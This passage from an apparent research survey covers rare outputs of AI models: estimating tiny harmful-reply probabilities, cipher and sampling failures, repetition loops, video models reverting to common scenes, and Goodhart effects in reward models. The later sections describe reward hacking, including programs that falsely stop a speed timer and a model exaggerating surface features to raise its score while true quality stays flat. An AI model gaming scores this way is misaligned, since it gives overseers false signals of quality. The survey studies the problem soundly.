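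Importance sampling was the most accurate method overall, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Wu and Hilton point out that the search for an input that produces the rare output can still fail badly. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, yet it is easy to estimate how often that output occurs if we treat the function as random.

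### Splitting in activation space

The ranking of the methods depends on how one penalises errors. Wu and Hilton score an estimate by

r − ln r − 1, where r = true probability / estimated probability.

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero scores infinity, so the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They propose a family of scores that stay finite when the estimate is zero and let the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

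They also propose an estimator that applies splitting, described in the section on sampling costs, to activations instead of inputs. It works as follows:

1. Record the activations just before the output layer for many random inputs, and rescale them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally.
2. Fit a heavy-tailed distribution to each coordinate, treating the coordinates as independent, and draw a population from the result.
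3. Give each member a margin, which is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The model outputs the target when the margin is above zero.
4. Set a threshold from the margins in the population, drop the members below it and copy the others.
5. Move the copies by small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold.
6. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply together the fractions that survived.

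If half the population survives each round, a probability of one in a billion takes about 30 rounds.

On the same benchmark of probabilities from 0.00001 down to 0.000000001, the two importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest targets. The splitting method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from one target to another. Under a score that penalised both kinds of error about equally, splitting came first for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition for the two-layer model. Under a score that penalised underestimates heavily and overestimates only lightly, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat splitting. A safety auditor might reasonably choose it because overestimating a risk is safer than underestimating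 it, but the estimates would still be inaccurate.

Splitting would be unbiased if the activations followed the fitted distribution and the random steps explored it fully. Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates, mostly for hexadecimal inputs, to a poor fit in the tails. Some activations the method reaches may also not correspond to any actual input. The reference probabilities are uncertain too, since a one-in-a-billion target appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives an error of about 48%. All the evidence comes from models with at most four layers, tested on inputs of unrelated tokens and outputs of one token.

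### Harmful outputs and forecasts for many users

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a larger model's whole reply to a fixed prompt is harmful. They tested five models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 such requests from a standard safety benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable reply, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful one. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful reply. For the other models, the share ranged from 0.3% to 16.6% with the most probable reply and from 18% to 99.5% with 10,000 random replies.

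Generating 10,000 replies per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw replies from a distribution in which harmful ones are more common, then weight each reply to correct for the change in distribution. For most requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted replies closely matched the rates observed in 10,000 ordinary ones. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report that 500 were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000.

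The comparison is weakest for the rarest outputs. An output with a probability of one in 10,000 appears on average only once in 10,000 ordinary replies, so its observed rate is very uncertain. The automatic judge that decides which replies are harmful can also make mistakes. If one reply in 10,000 were harmful and the judge wrongly flagged harmless replies at the same rate, about half of the flagged replies would be false alarms. Better sampling would not remove them.

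A company also needs to know how a model will respond to far more prompts than it can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this using a prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that the prompt produces a given behaviour when the model answers it repeatedly. As Parulekar and Liu describe, the method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict from a small set of prompts how the risk grows with the number of prompts.

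The method extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose that of 1,000 prompts, 100 have an elicitation probability above 10^-8, 10 above 10^-6 and one above 10^-4. Each hundredfold increase in probability makes prompts ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 100, although no prompt in the test had a probability close to that.

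Angell and colleagues made forecasts of this type from their own estimates for each prompt, and report that the forecasts accurately predicted both the average and the worst risk on held-out prompts. They note that the earlier work had to use hand-made substitutes for these probabilities. Such forecasts assume that the pattern continues and that future prompts resemble the tested ones. The second assumption is fragile, because Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can shift a prompt's risk by several orders of magnitude.

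## How do language and image models respond to unlikely prompts?

Most people who want an unusual output describe it in a prompt rather than masking tokens or weighting samples. The prompt may resemble nothing in the training data, as a string of 40 random tokens would. It may be an ordinary request whose correct answer is a string that hardly anyone would write. Or it may combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way, as a request for snow on a beach does.

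For a prompt of random tokens, the data conditional would be the distribution of real texts that begin with those tokens. If no real text begins with them, the data conditional doesn't exist, so a response can't be faithful to it. The model conditional still exists, and an ordinary sample is faithful to it, however odd the result. Whether the model should reply with a question or a guess is a convention for developers to choose.

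When a request has one correct answer, such as decoding a cipher, the data conditional in principle puts all the probability on the correct string, however common or rare that string is in ordinary writing.

How to judge an image of an unusual combination depends on whether real examples exist. Photographs of snowy beaches exist, and the people in them wear coats. A faithful sample should therefore change the clothing as well as the sand, although the prompt mentions only snow. Nobody has photographed a lion with horns, so the data provide no conditional distribution to compare the image with, and the user can judge only whether it matches the prompt.

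### Correct answers that are unlikely strings

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 was less accurate on simple text tasks when the correct answer was improbable. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. When reversing a list of words, it was right 97% and 53% of the time, respectively. A program that followed the rule for either task would score the same on probable and improbable answers, because the rule is equally simple for both.

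The errors tend to be fluent. In one example, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The first four words of the wrong answer have the right lengths, and "not" is correct. GPT-4 seems to have extracted some information from the cipher and filled in the rest with plausible English.

Bayes' rule explains why this happens. The probability of an answer given the prompt is proportional to

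P(answer) × P(prompt | answer).

The first factor is the prior, or how common the string is in text generally. The second is how well the string fits the prompt. Suppose a common sentence is a million times as probable beforehand as the correct string. If the model's partial decoding favours the correct string by 10,000 to 1, the common sentence is still 100 times as probable. If more careful decoding favours the correct string by a billion to 1, the correct string becomes 1,000 times as probable as the common sentence. With perfect decoding, the prior has no effect. The prior is therefore harmful only when the model is unsure what the prompt implies.

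The probability of the prompt cancels out of this calculation, which fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that the probability of the input generally mattered less than that of the output. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences instead of decoding them, it scored 21% on probable inputs and 11% on improbable ones.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which should strengthen the evidence for the correct answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy on ciphers still fell from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. It also used more reasoning tokens on the unlikely answers. The researchers suggest that the gap remains because the same prior affects the intermediate steps, which are also generated text, and because the model may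 favour chains of reasoning that lead to plausible answers.

High accuracy can hide the effect of task rarity. On most tasks with a common and a rare version, o1-preview did about equally well on both. For example, it scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters, but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. When the researchers made a sorting task harder, its accuracy differed clearly between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order.

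Later evidence is less direct. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes an example in which GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of three. The correct answer is "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o described the right method but answered "ranker zlmqwe", replacing the first nonsense word with an English one and decoding the second correctly.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight newer models on probability problems. Average accuracy was 0.96 on standard exercises and 0.59 on counterintuitive ones. Accuracy fell by over 20% when they disguised well-known problems, which suggests that the models partly relied on familiar wording. Unlike the cipher tests, these tests did not vary the probability of the correct answer while holding the task fixed, so the results show a broader sensitivity to familiarity. Models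 that can run code can avoid the problem on ciphers altogether, because a program applies the rule regardless of how likely the resulting sentence is.

A common way to improve accuracy is to sample repeatedly and take the most frequent answer, but this can make this kind of error worse. If a model returns the common sentence 60% of the time and the correct string 30% of the time, a majority vote over many samples will almost always choose the common sentence.

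### Asking for a distribution in words

A user might also want a set of outputs in given proportions. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, tried the simplest case. They asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and repeated each request 100 times in separate conversations. When the stated probability of a "1" was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Above 50%, they nearly always answered "1". All eight models they tested behaved this way, and raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to its maximum made almost no difference. (Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, and higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance.)

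The models could calculate the right probabilities without following them in their answers. In one problem about assigning fragments of RNA to genes, all five models tested calculated that they should answer "A" 40% of the time, but they almost never gave that answer.

Asking for several answers in one reply brings the average closer to the correct probability but introduces a different error. If each of ten independent draws has a 15% chance of being a "1", the set will contain exactly one "1" about 35% of the time and three or more about 18% of the time. Most models produced exactly one "1" far too often, as if every set had to be representative, while Qwen 3 produced none in 98.8% of sets.

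Telling a model that a process is fair does not reliably make its probabilities more accurate. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek-Chat was asked for a die roll, it assigned its answer a probability of 0.3 if the prompt didn't mention fairness and 0.593 if it did. The correct probability is 0.167.

In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) asked whether any prompt, whether or not it described the distribution, could make a language model produce a chosen next-token distribution. They used gradients to search for prompts that brought four language models as close to each target distribution as possible, measured by KL divergence. Some prompts consisted of real tokens, while others were "soft" prompts, lists of vectors that need not correspond to any token and so give the search more freedom.

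The difficulty of matching a target distribution depended on its entropy, or how evenly it spread its probability. The search came close to targets that put nearly all their probability on one token and to targets that were nearly uniform. Random targets with entropy in between were hard to match, even with soft prompts. They were easier to match if a few tokens stood out, and targets produced by a language model were easier still, even if it wasn't the model being prompted.

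The architecture accounts for at least part of this. Llama 3.2-1B, one of the models tested, computes scores for about 128,000 tokens from a list of 2,048 numbers, so it cannot produce most patterns of scores, whatever the prompt. Randomly initialized models showed the same rise and fall in difficulty, which means pretraining does not cause it.

The KL divergence, like the training loss, gives rare outcomes very little weight, so a close match in this experiment doesn't show that a prompt can set the probability of a rare token. The reliable way to get a stated probability is to draw the random number outside the model. Yang and Zhang found that models produced the correct proportions when asked to write and run sampling code.

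### Strange and nearly empty prompts

When a prompt gives little or no information, a model's output reflects what it tends to write by default. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open-weight models short, neutral openings such as "Actually," and let them write up to 4,096 tokens. They left out the chat template, the standard markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. With the template, the output was often just a request for clarification. Without it, the models wrote about a very wide range of subjects, though the most common ones differed between model families. Over half of the output from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models was programming or mathematics.

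Of the 256,000 outputs, 6.8% degenerated into repetition. Kwon and Zou counted an output if it repeated a phrase of at least ten characters five or more times in a row and the repetition made up at least 5% of the text. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. The repeated phrases averaged 186 characters, so many were whole sentences. Some were polite closings such as offers of further help, others were formatting marks, and a few Llama outputs repeated links to personal social media accounts. Over 96% of the loops continued until the model reached the token limit.

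Real texts that begin with "Actually," seldom end in repetition, so these outputs do not match the data distribution conditioned on that opening. They generally started well. Among the outputs that degenerated, repetition began after about 3,000 characters on average for DeepSeek and after more than 6,000 for GPT-OSS and Qwen. A test of only the first paragraph would have missed most of the repetition.

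Random prompts can produce much higher rates. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) estimates how often strings of 40 randomly generated tokens lead to extremely long or repetitive replies. The table gives some of the results for one common distribution of prompts. A reply counts as repetitive if it scores at least 0.99 on a repetition scale from 0 to 1.

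| Model | Reply of at least 20,000 tokens | Repetitive reply |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 23% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% | Not tested |

A model's typical reply can be short even when its longest replies are very long. GPT-OSS-20B's median reply, for example, was about 330 tokens. When GPT-5.4 reached the token limit, it had nearly always used all its tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. Claude's figure is hard to compare with the others because its provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts.

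These percentages don't show how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use, since people rarely enter 40 random tokens. They also depend heavily on how the researchers generate the prompts. GPT-OSS-20B's output exceeded 20,000 tokens 31% of the time when the prompts were based on its own vocabulary, instead of 1.8%. In other cases, changing the prompt distribution changed the estimate by up to a factor of 100. "Random text" is therefore too vague a description to assign a probability to.

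### How a repetition loop starts

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, separate the chance of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. If R is the chance of entering and ρ is the highest chance of staying for one more token, the probability of a loop that needs at least ℓ further tokens is at most

R × ρ^ℓ.

When R is 20%, ρ is 0.99 and ℓ is 100, the bound is 7.3%. Halving R halves the bound, whereas lowering ρ to 0.97 reduces it to about 1%.

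Whether a model starts looping often depends on very few tokens. In one test, a Llama model continued passages from Wikipedia, and 5.9% of its texts degenerated into loops under ordinary sampling. Lee and colleagues went back to the start of each loop, replaced the first two tokens with other likely ones and let the model continue. The rate fell to 0.7%. With greedy decoding, it fell from 26.6% to 10.8%.

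A small experiment by Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, shows how a model can enter a loop that is unlikely given its training data. They trained a network on walks through a graph. Each walk begins at a start node and passes through a junction with five branches, one of which leads to the goal. At every node, the walker moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3.

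The network had difficulty learning which branch was correct. A model that cannot distinguish the branches splits the 0.7 probability of going forward equally among them, giving each 0.14. Returning to the start has probability 0.3, making it the most likely single action, so greedy decoding always goes back. The trained network behaved much like this. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, whereas choosing a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%.

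The network's predictions at the junction don't match the data, and greedy decoding adds a second error because it doesn't sample from the network's distribution. Higher temperatures fix only the second error. In a version of the task where the walks sometimes explored wrong branches, the network at temperature 1 still took an average of 67 steps, compared with 25 for a model that had learned the walks perfectly.

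Real models show the same pattern. On competition mathematics with greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model whose outputs it was trained on looped in 4%. The rates would match if the small model had copied the larger one perfectly. A model that can't work out the next step in a proof can always repeat the previous one, and OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

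Even models that rarely loop on ordinary problems can loop on tasks that require long, repetitive work. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang et al., 2026) collected 700 such tasks, including long division and logical paradoxes. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on about 5% of them when reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62%. In the loops that repeated statements, the model usually restated the same ideas in different words before repeating itself exactly.

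### Why the loop continues

Once a text repeats itself, each repetition makes the next more likely. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) gives an example in which the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rises from 0.03 to almost 1 as the prompt repeats the sentence "Answer is A". *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) finds that, in text the model itself generated, the probability of repeating rises nearly steadily with each repetition.

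This can be a correct inference from the training data. Pipis and colleagues changed their graph task so that one walk in 1,000 went back and forth between the start and the junction indefinitely. In a normal walk, each such round trip has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In a looping walk it is certain. After k round trips, the odds that the walk is one of the looping ones are therefore about

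0.001 / 0.21^k.

The odds that a walk is a looping one are 1 to 200 after one round trip, better than even after five and about 55 to 1 after seven. By then a perfect model would assign a high probability to the loop continuing, and the trained network's probability of going back also rose towards 1. When the training data contained no looping walks, that probability stayed roughly constant. Web pages that repeat one line hundreds of times could have the same effect on a language model. If so, continuing the loop would match the training data's conditional distribution given the text so far, and the model's only error would be entering the loop.

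Some sampling methods can prevent a model from leaving a loop. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which Kwon and Zou used, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability is at least 90%. If the token that continues the loop has a probability of at least 90%, the model cannot output any other. This probably helps explain why nearly all their loops ran to the token limit.

Compressing a model also makes loops more common. When Lee and colleagues removed parts of a Llama model to save memory and then retrained it briefly, the share of degenerate texts rose from 5.9% to between 12% and 15%, and to over 60% with greedy decoding. They attribute this partly to the loss of near-ties. Where the original model gave several continuations similar probabilities, the smaller one often strongly favored one, which left fewer ways out of a loop.

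### Familiar things in unfamiliar combinations

When asked for an unusual combination, image and video models are more likely to return the usual version than nonsense, which they seldom produce. Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *DCR*, wrote 400 prompts for scenes that are possible but rare, such as a rainbow at night or a glowing clay pot, and gave them to three video models. GPT-4o judged that the videos had reverted to the common arrangement for 52% of the prompts with CogVideoX, 47% with Mochi and 38% with HunyuanVideo. A prompt for a snowy beach, for example, produced a sunny one without snow, and the rainbow appeared in daylight.

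*RADIANCE* (2026) describes two ways the common object can suppress the rare attribute. The model may omit the attribute, drawing an ordinary dolphin when asked for one with thorns, or it may blend the parts of the request incorrectly. When asked for a glowing clay pot, Mochi produced a glowing sphere. These failures can happen even if the model draws each part well by itself.

A combination can be far rarer than its parts. If two features each appear in one image in 1,000 and are independent, a dataset of a billion images contains about 1,000 examples of both together. If the features tend to exclude each other, as snow and beaches do, the dataset contains fewer, perhaps none. Models probably succeed less often as combinations get rarer, but the overall rates from Kang and Zwicker do not show how quickly success falls. Their prompts also vary in difficulty for reasons other than rarity.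 A rainbow in a dark sky, for example, requires unusual lighting as well as an unusual pairing.

Stronger guidance may not help with unlikely prompts, because it amplifies the difference between the model's scores with and without the prompt. If the prompted score already points towards a sunny beach, stronger guidance pushes the output further in that direction. Kang and Zwicker's comparison suggests that this happens, since Mochi's output looked almost the same when they replaced "snowy beach" with "tropical beach".

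The DCR method is meant to steer a video model away from the common version of an unlikely prompt. A language model first rewrites the prompt, replacing the rare element with its usual counterpart. At each denoising step, the video model computes one push for the original prompt and a weaker one for the rewritten prompt. DCR takes the difference between the two and removes from the original push any part that points in that direction. It does this mainly late in the middle stage of denoising, because doing it from the start disrupted the layout of the scene.

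On Mochi, DCR reduced the share of reverted videos from 47% to 31% with no visible loss of quality. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but no humans independently checked GPT-4o's judgments, and the same family of models wrote the alternative prompts. Without any correction, HunyuanVideo's rate was already more than halfway from Mochi's 47% to the 31% reached with DCR.

Kang and Zwicker also used the common version as a negative prompt, which pushes samples away from everything it describes. This worked less well: the reversion rate fell only to 44%, and image quality dropped. The frames for the rainbow at night were nearly black because the negative prompt had removed the sky and the rainbow along with the daylight.

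Other methods pair the unlikely prompt with a more common one. *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) supplements "a horned lion" with "a horned animal". Many real animals have horns, so the model has learned that part of the distribution better. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) instead sets one internal scaling factor in existing image models to 1.3, without retraining, and reports that rare elements then appear in the images.

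If so small a change can bring out the horns or the snow, the model had already learned enough to draw them but gave them too little probability in its ordinary response to the prompt. These remedies therefore deliberately move samples away from the model conditional to try to get closer to what the user meant. The evidence for them mostly concerns whether the requested elements appear and whether the picture looks good. There is little evidence on whether a hundred generated snowy beaches would vary as much as real ones do.

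### When models revert and when they collapse

A model reverts to a more common output only when that output fits most of the request. A sunny beach, for example, fits every word of "a snowy beach with waves" except "snowy", and a fluent but incorrect sentence can match much of what a model has decoded from a cipher. This failure is most likely when the alternative is much more common than the correct output and the model has only weak evidence against it. Better reasoning makes the failure less likely by strengthening that evidence.

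Loops have different causes. They are most common in small, compressed or imperfectly trained models, at low temperatures, and on long tasks where the next useful step is hard to find. An odd prompt is not enough to cause one. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* cites a finding that sentences of random tokens reinforce themselves less than ordinary sentences do, so a loop is more likely to consist of a stock phrase than of gibberish. In that sense, a looping model has also returned to common text, but it gets stuck repeating it.

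Mistakes can also build up without any repetition. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) finds that, in both reasoning and ordinary models, each part of a long answer is less likely to be correct if more of the earlier parts were wrong. This may be partly because hard questions produce errors throughout. But the pattern would also be expected if a model treats its own mistakes as part of the prompt, which becomes less like its training data as the mistakes accumulate.

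Reverting does less damage to each output, but it is harder to detect. A short program can find a phrase repeated five times and stop the model, whereas a sunny beach passes every quality test unless someone checks for snow. Generating more samples and keeping those that pass such a check works if the model sometimes gets the prompt right. But Kang and Zwicker's 47% is an average over prompts, and for some of them Mochi may revert almost every time. Filtering would then require as many samples as it does for any other rare event.

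## When does conditioning on an impressive result select what only looks good?

Keeping only the outputs that pass a check, such as a test for snow in a picture of a beach, works if few wrong outputs pass it compared with right ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a passing output is good = P(good and passes) / P(bad and passes).

A harder test lowers both probabilities. The odds improve only if bad outputs drop out faster than good ones.

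Suppose a language model writes replacements for a slow program, and an automatic timer measures how much faster each one runs. One program in 100,000 happens to stop the timer early, so it passes the test however large a speed-up the user requires. Real speed-ups get rarer as they get larger.

| Required speed-up | Programs that are really this fast | Programs that stop the timer | Odds that a passing program is really this fast |
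|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 5 times | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 to 1 |
| 20 times | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 100 |

The timer is reliable when a user asks for a twofold speed-up, but when the user asks for a twentyfold one, 99% of the programs returned appear that fast only because they make the timer give a false reading. Better sampling would not help, because these programs meet the condition the user specified.

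The user can get some warning from the pass rate. As the user raises the requirement, the rate falls from about 1 in 100 to 11 in 100,000 and then to 1 in 100,000, where it stays no matter how much higher the requirement goes. If a stricter test no longer lowers the pass rate, the remaining passes probably don't depend on quality.

The reversal doesn't happen with every test. A sound proof checker accepts almost no false proofs, so a proof it accepts is probably real even if the theorem is very difficult. The main remaining risk is that the user wrote down a different theorem from the one they meant.

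### True value plus error

Most scorers return a number instead of a verdict. We can write the score as U = V + X, where V is the output's true value and X is the scorer's error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how E[V | U ≥ t], the average true value of outputs scoring at least t, changes as t rises. Two of its theorems have opposite conclusions. Both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

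Their Theorem 6 covers errors with very light tails, such as normal ones. If V has no upper limit and

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0,

then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit. A higher score keeps leading to better outputs.

Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. If X is subexponential and the tail of V is lighter by a sufficient margin, meaning that

t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1,

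then E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V]. Outputs with extreme scores are then no better on average than outputs chosen at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

The table shows the average true value, V, of the outputs that pass. V is standard normal, so its average over all outputs is 0. The exponential error has rate 1, and the Pareto error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x above 1.

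| Share of outputs that pass | Normal error | Exponential error | Pareto error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.88 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.80 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 1 in a million | 3.50 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

When value and error are independent and both standard normal, each contributes half of any score on average. Selecting high-scoring outputs therefore still selects for high value, though less effectively than a perfect scorer would. With a perfect scorer, the top one in a million outputs would have an average value of 4.95.

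With exponential error, an output of value v passes with probability e^(v − t) if v is below t. Conditioning on a pass therefore multiplies the density of V by e^v, which moves the bell curve's centre from 0 to 1. Raising t doesn't move the centre further, so the average levels off at 1. Neither theorem covers this case, which lies on the border between them.

With Pareto error, the average value peaks at about 0.84, when roughly one output in five passes, and then falls back towards 0 as fewer pass. The fall is an example of the single big jump described in the section on probability theory, and here the jump is in the scorer's error.

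The same reasoning explains all three results. A high score can come from value or from error, and the most likely mixture is the one where a small increase in either would lower its log density by the same amount. At value v, the log density of V falls at rate v. At error x, the log density of the error falls at rate x for normal error, 1 for exponential error and 3/x for Pareto error. Setting the rates equal gives v = x, v = 1 and v = 3/x, so with Pareto error v goes to zero as the error grows.

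A real scorer's error may usually be normal but occasionally huge. Selection then works well until the threshold reaches scores that are unlikely without a huge error, so tests at lower thresholds would not reveal the problem.

### When the worst outputs have the largest errors

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of value. They give a counterexample to the hope that a scorer only needs to be right on average at each level of quality. V is standard normal. The error is zero when V is outside the range from −1 to 1, and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when V is inside it. All the errors have light tails, yet outputs of middling value take over at high thresholds because only they can get lucky. (The paper gives the limit of the average value as 0. It is actually 1, since outputs near the top of the range need slightly less luck, but either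 way the average stops growing.)

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases in which value and error depend on each other. When both are normal with mean zero, the share of a high score that is real is

(Var V + Cov) / (Var V + Var X + 2 Cov),

where Cov is the covariance between value and error. They assume that the value varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive share. Without that assumption, the share can be negative. If Var V is 1, Var X is 4 and Cov is −1.5, it is −0.25, so each extra point of score *lowers* the expected value by a quarter of a point. A scorer that likes confident wording could behave this way if the least accurate answers were also the most confident.

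Their other case combines an exponential value with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the value is close to zero. As the threshold m rises, the average value of the outputs that pass falls towards zero. In the simplest version it falls as 1/m, so at a threshold of 100 the average is about 0.01, compared with 1 for outputs chosen at random. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Predicting the effect of selection therefore requires knowing which outputs have the large errors, as well as how heavy the tail is.

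### What happens with real reward models

Developers usually train a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. They then use it to train the language model further, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model to keep the answers from changing too much.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty may not help if the scores have heavy tails. Suppose a score exceeds x with probability 1/x², so one answer in 100 million scores above 10,000. A model could give such answers one time in 1,000 and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by about 20, while its KL divergence from the original model would be only 0.01 nats. If these high scores are mostly error, the answers are no better than the model's usual ones.

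"Catastrophic Goodhart" (2024) looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts by the chat model Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. So did the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The paper also searched for high-scoring strings with an adversarial method that follows the reward model's gradients, which can mislead as the classifier gradients did in an earlier section. A model that produced the best string 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, while its KL divergence from the original model would be more than 13 nats.

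This was mildly reassuring about those two models. But 16,000 samples are too few to reveal much about errors that occur once in a million, and errors can depend on value even when scores are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect this dependence explains why true reward fell under strong optimisation in earlier experiments.

Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, is close to conditioning on a score in the top 1/n. Its KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 8.0 nats for n = 8,192, about one nat less than exact conditioning on the top 1/n. The selected answer's score tends to be too high, just as the winning bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated the item's worth.

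*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n avoids the worst outcome of the KL penalty if the chance of a score above x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ). The winner's expected score then grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ), so a small divergence can't produce an enormous score. The result doesn't cover power laws like the one above, and it limits only the score, so the winner's true value may still be no better than average.

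In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state as their main theorem that true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. The theorem needs a further condition, that average true reward also changes direction at most once as the score increases. If quality dropped in the top 10% of scores, recovered in the top 0.1% and collapsed in the top one in ten million, the winner's quality would fall, rise and fall again as n grew. A developer who stops at the first peak could then miss a later one, and a developer who sees steady improvement can't be sure it will last.

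One remedy is to select less aggressively. This can mean picking among the n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked, or drawing the number of answers at random. The HedgeTune algorithm finds the selection strength that gives the highest true reward, but it requires a set of answers with known true rewards.

The most detailed recent measurements come from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its preference comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest true reward that each small model reached.

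This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and growth in proportion to log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which growth pattern is right. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1%. The pattern persisted when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the preferences.

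They also prove an upper bound in a simplified setting where the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ:

gain in true reward ≤ σ √( 2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)) ).

A dataset of M comparisons between pairs of answers covers at most 2M answers. If a share p of possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, about 2pM of the answers in the data are relevant, and the data contain no information about any others. Selection can therefore gain no more than the best of 2pM normal draws. By this reasoning, the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the amount of relevant data, and selecting from more candidates than that mostly favors error.

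During training, a model's score can also rise without any improvement in what the score is meant to measure. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a score for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the smoothed score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The model exaggerated those features until its answers reached the length limit. Because the score was deliberately crude, the experiment doesn't show how common this is.

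Using several reward models together helps if they make different mistakes, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces the problem without eliminating it. Reward models trained on similar data are likely to overrate some of the same answers.

### Sampling from the top fraction

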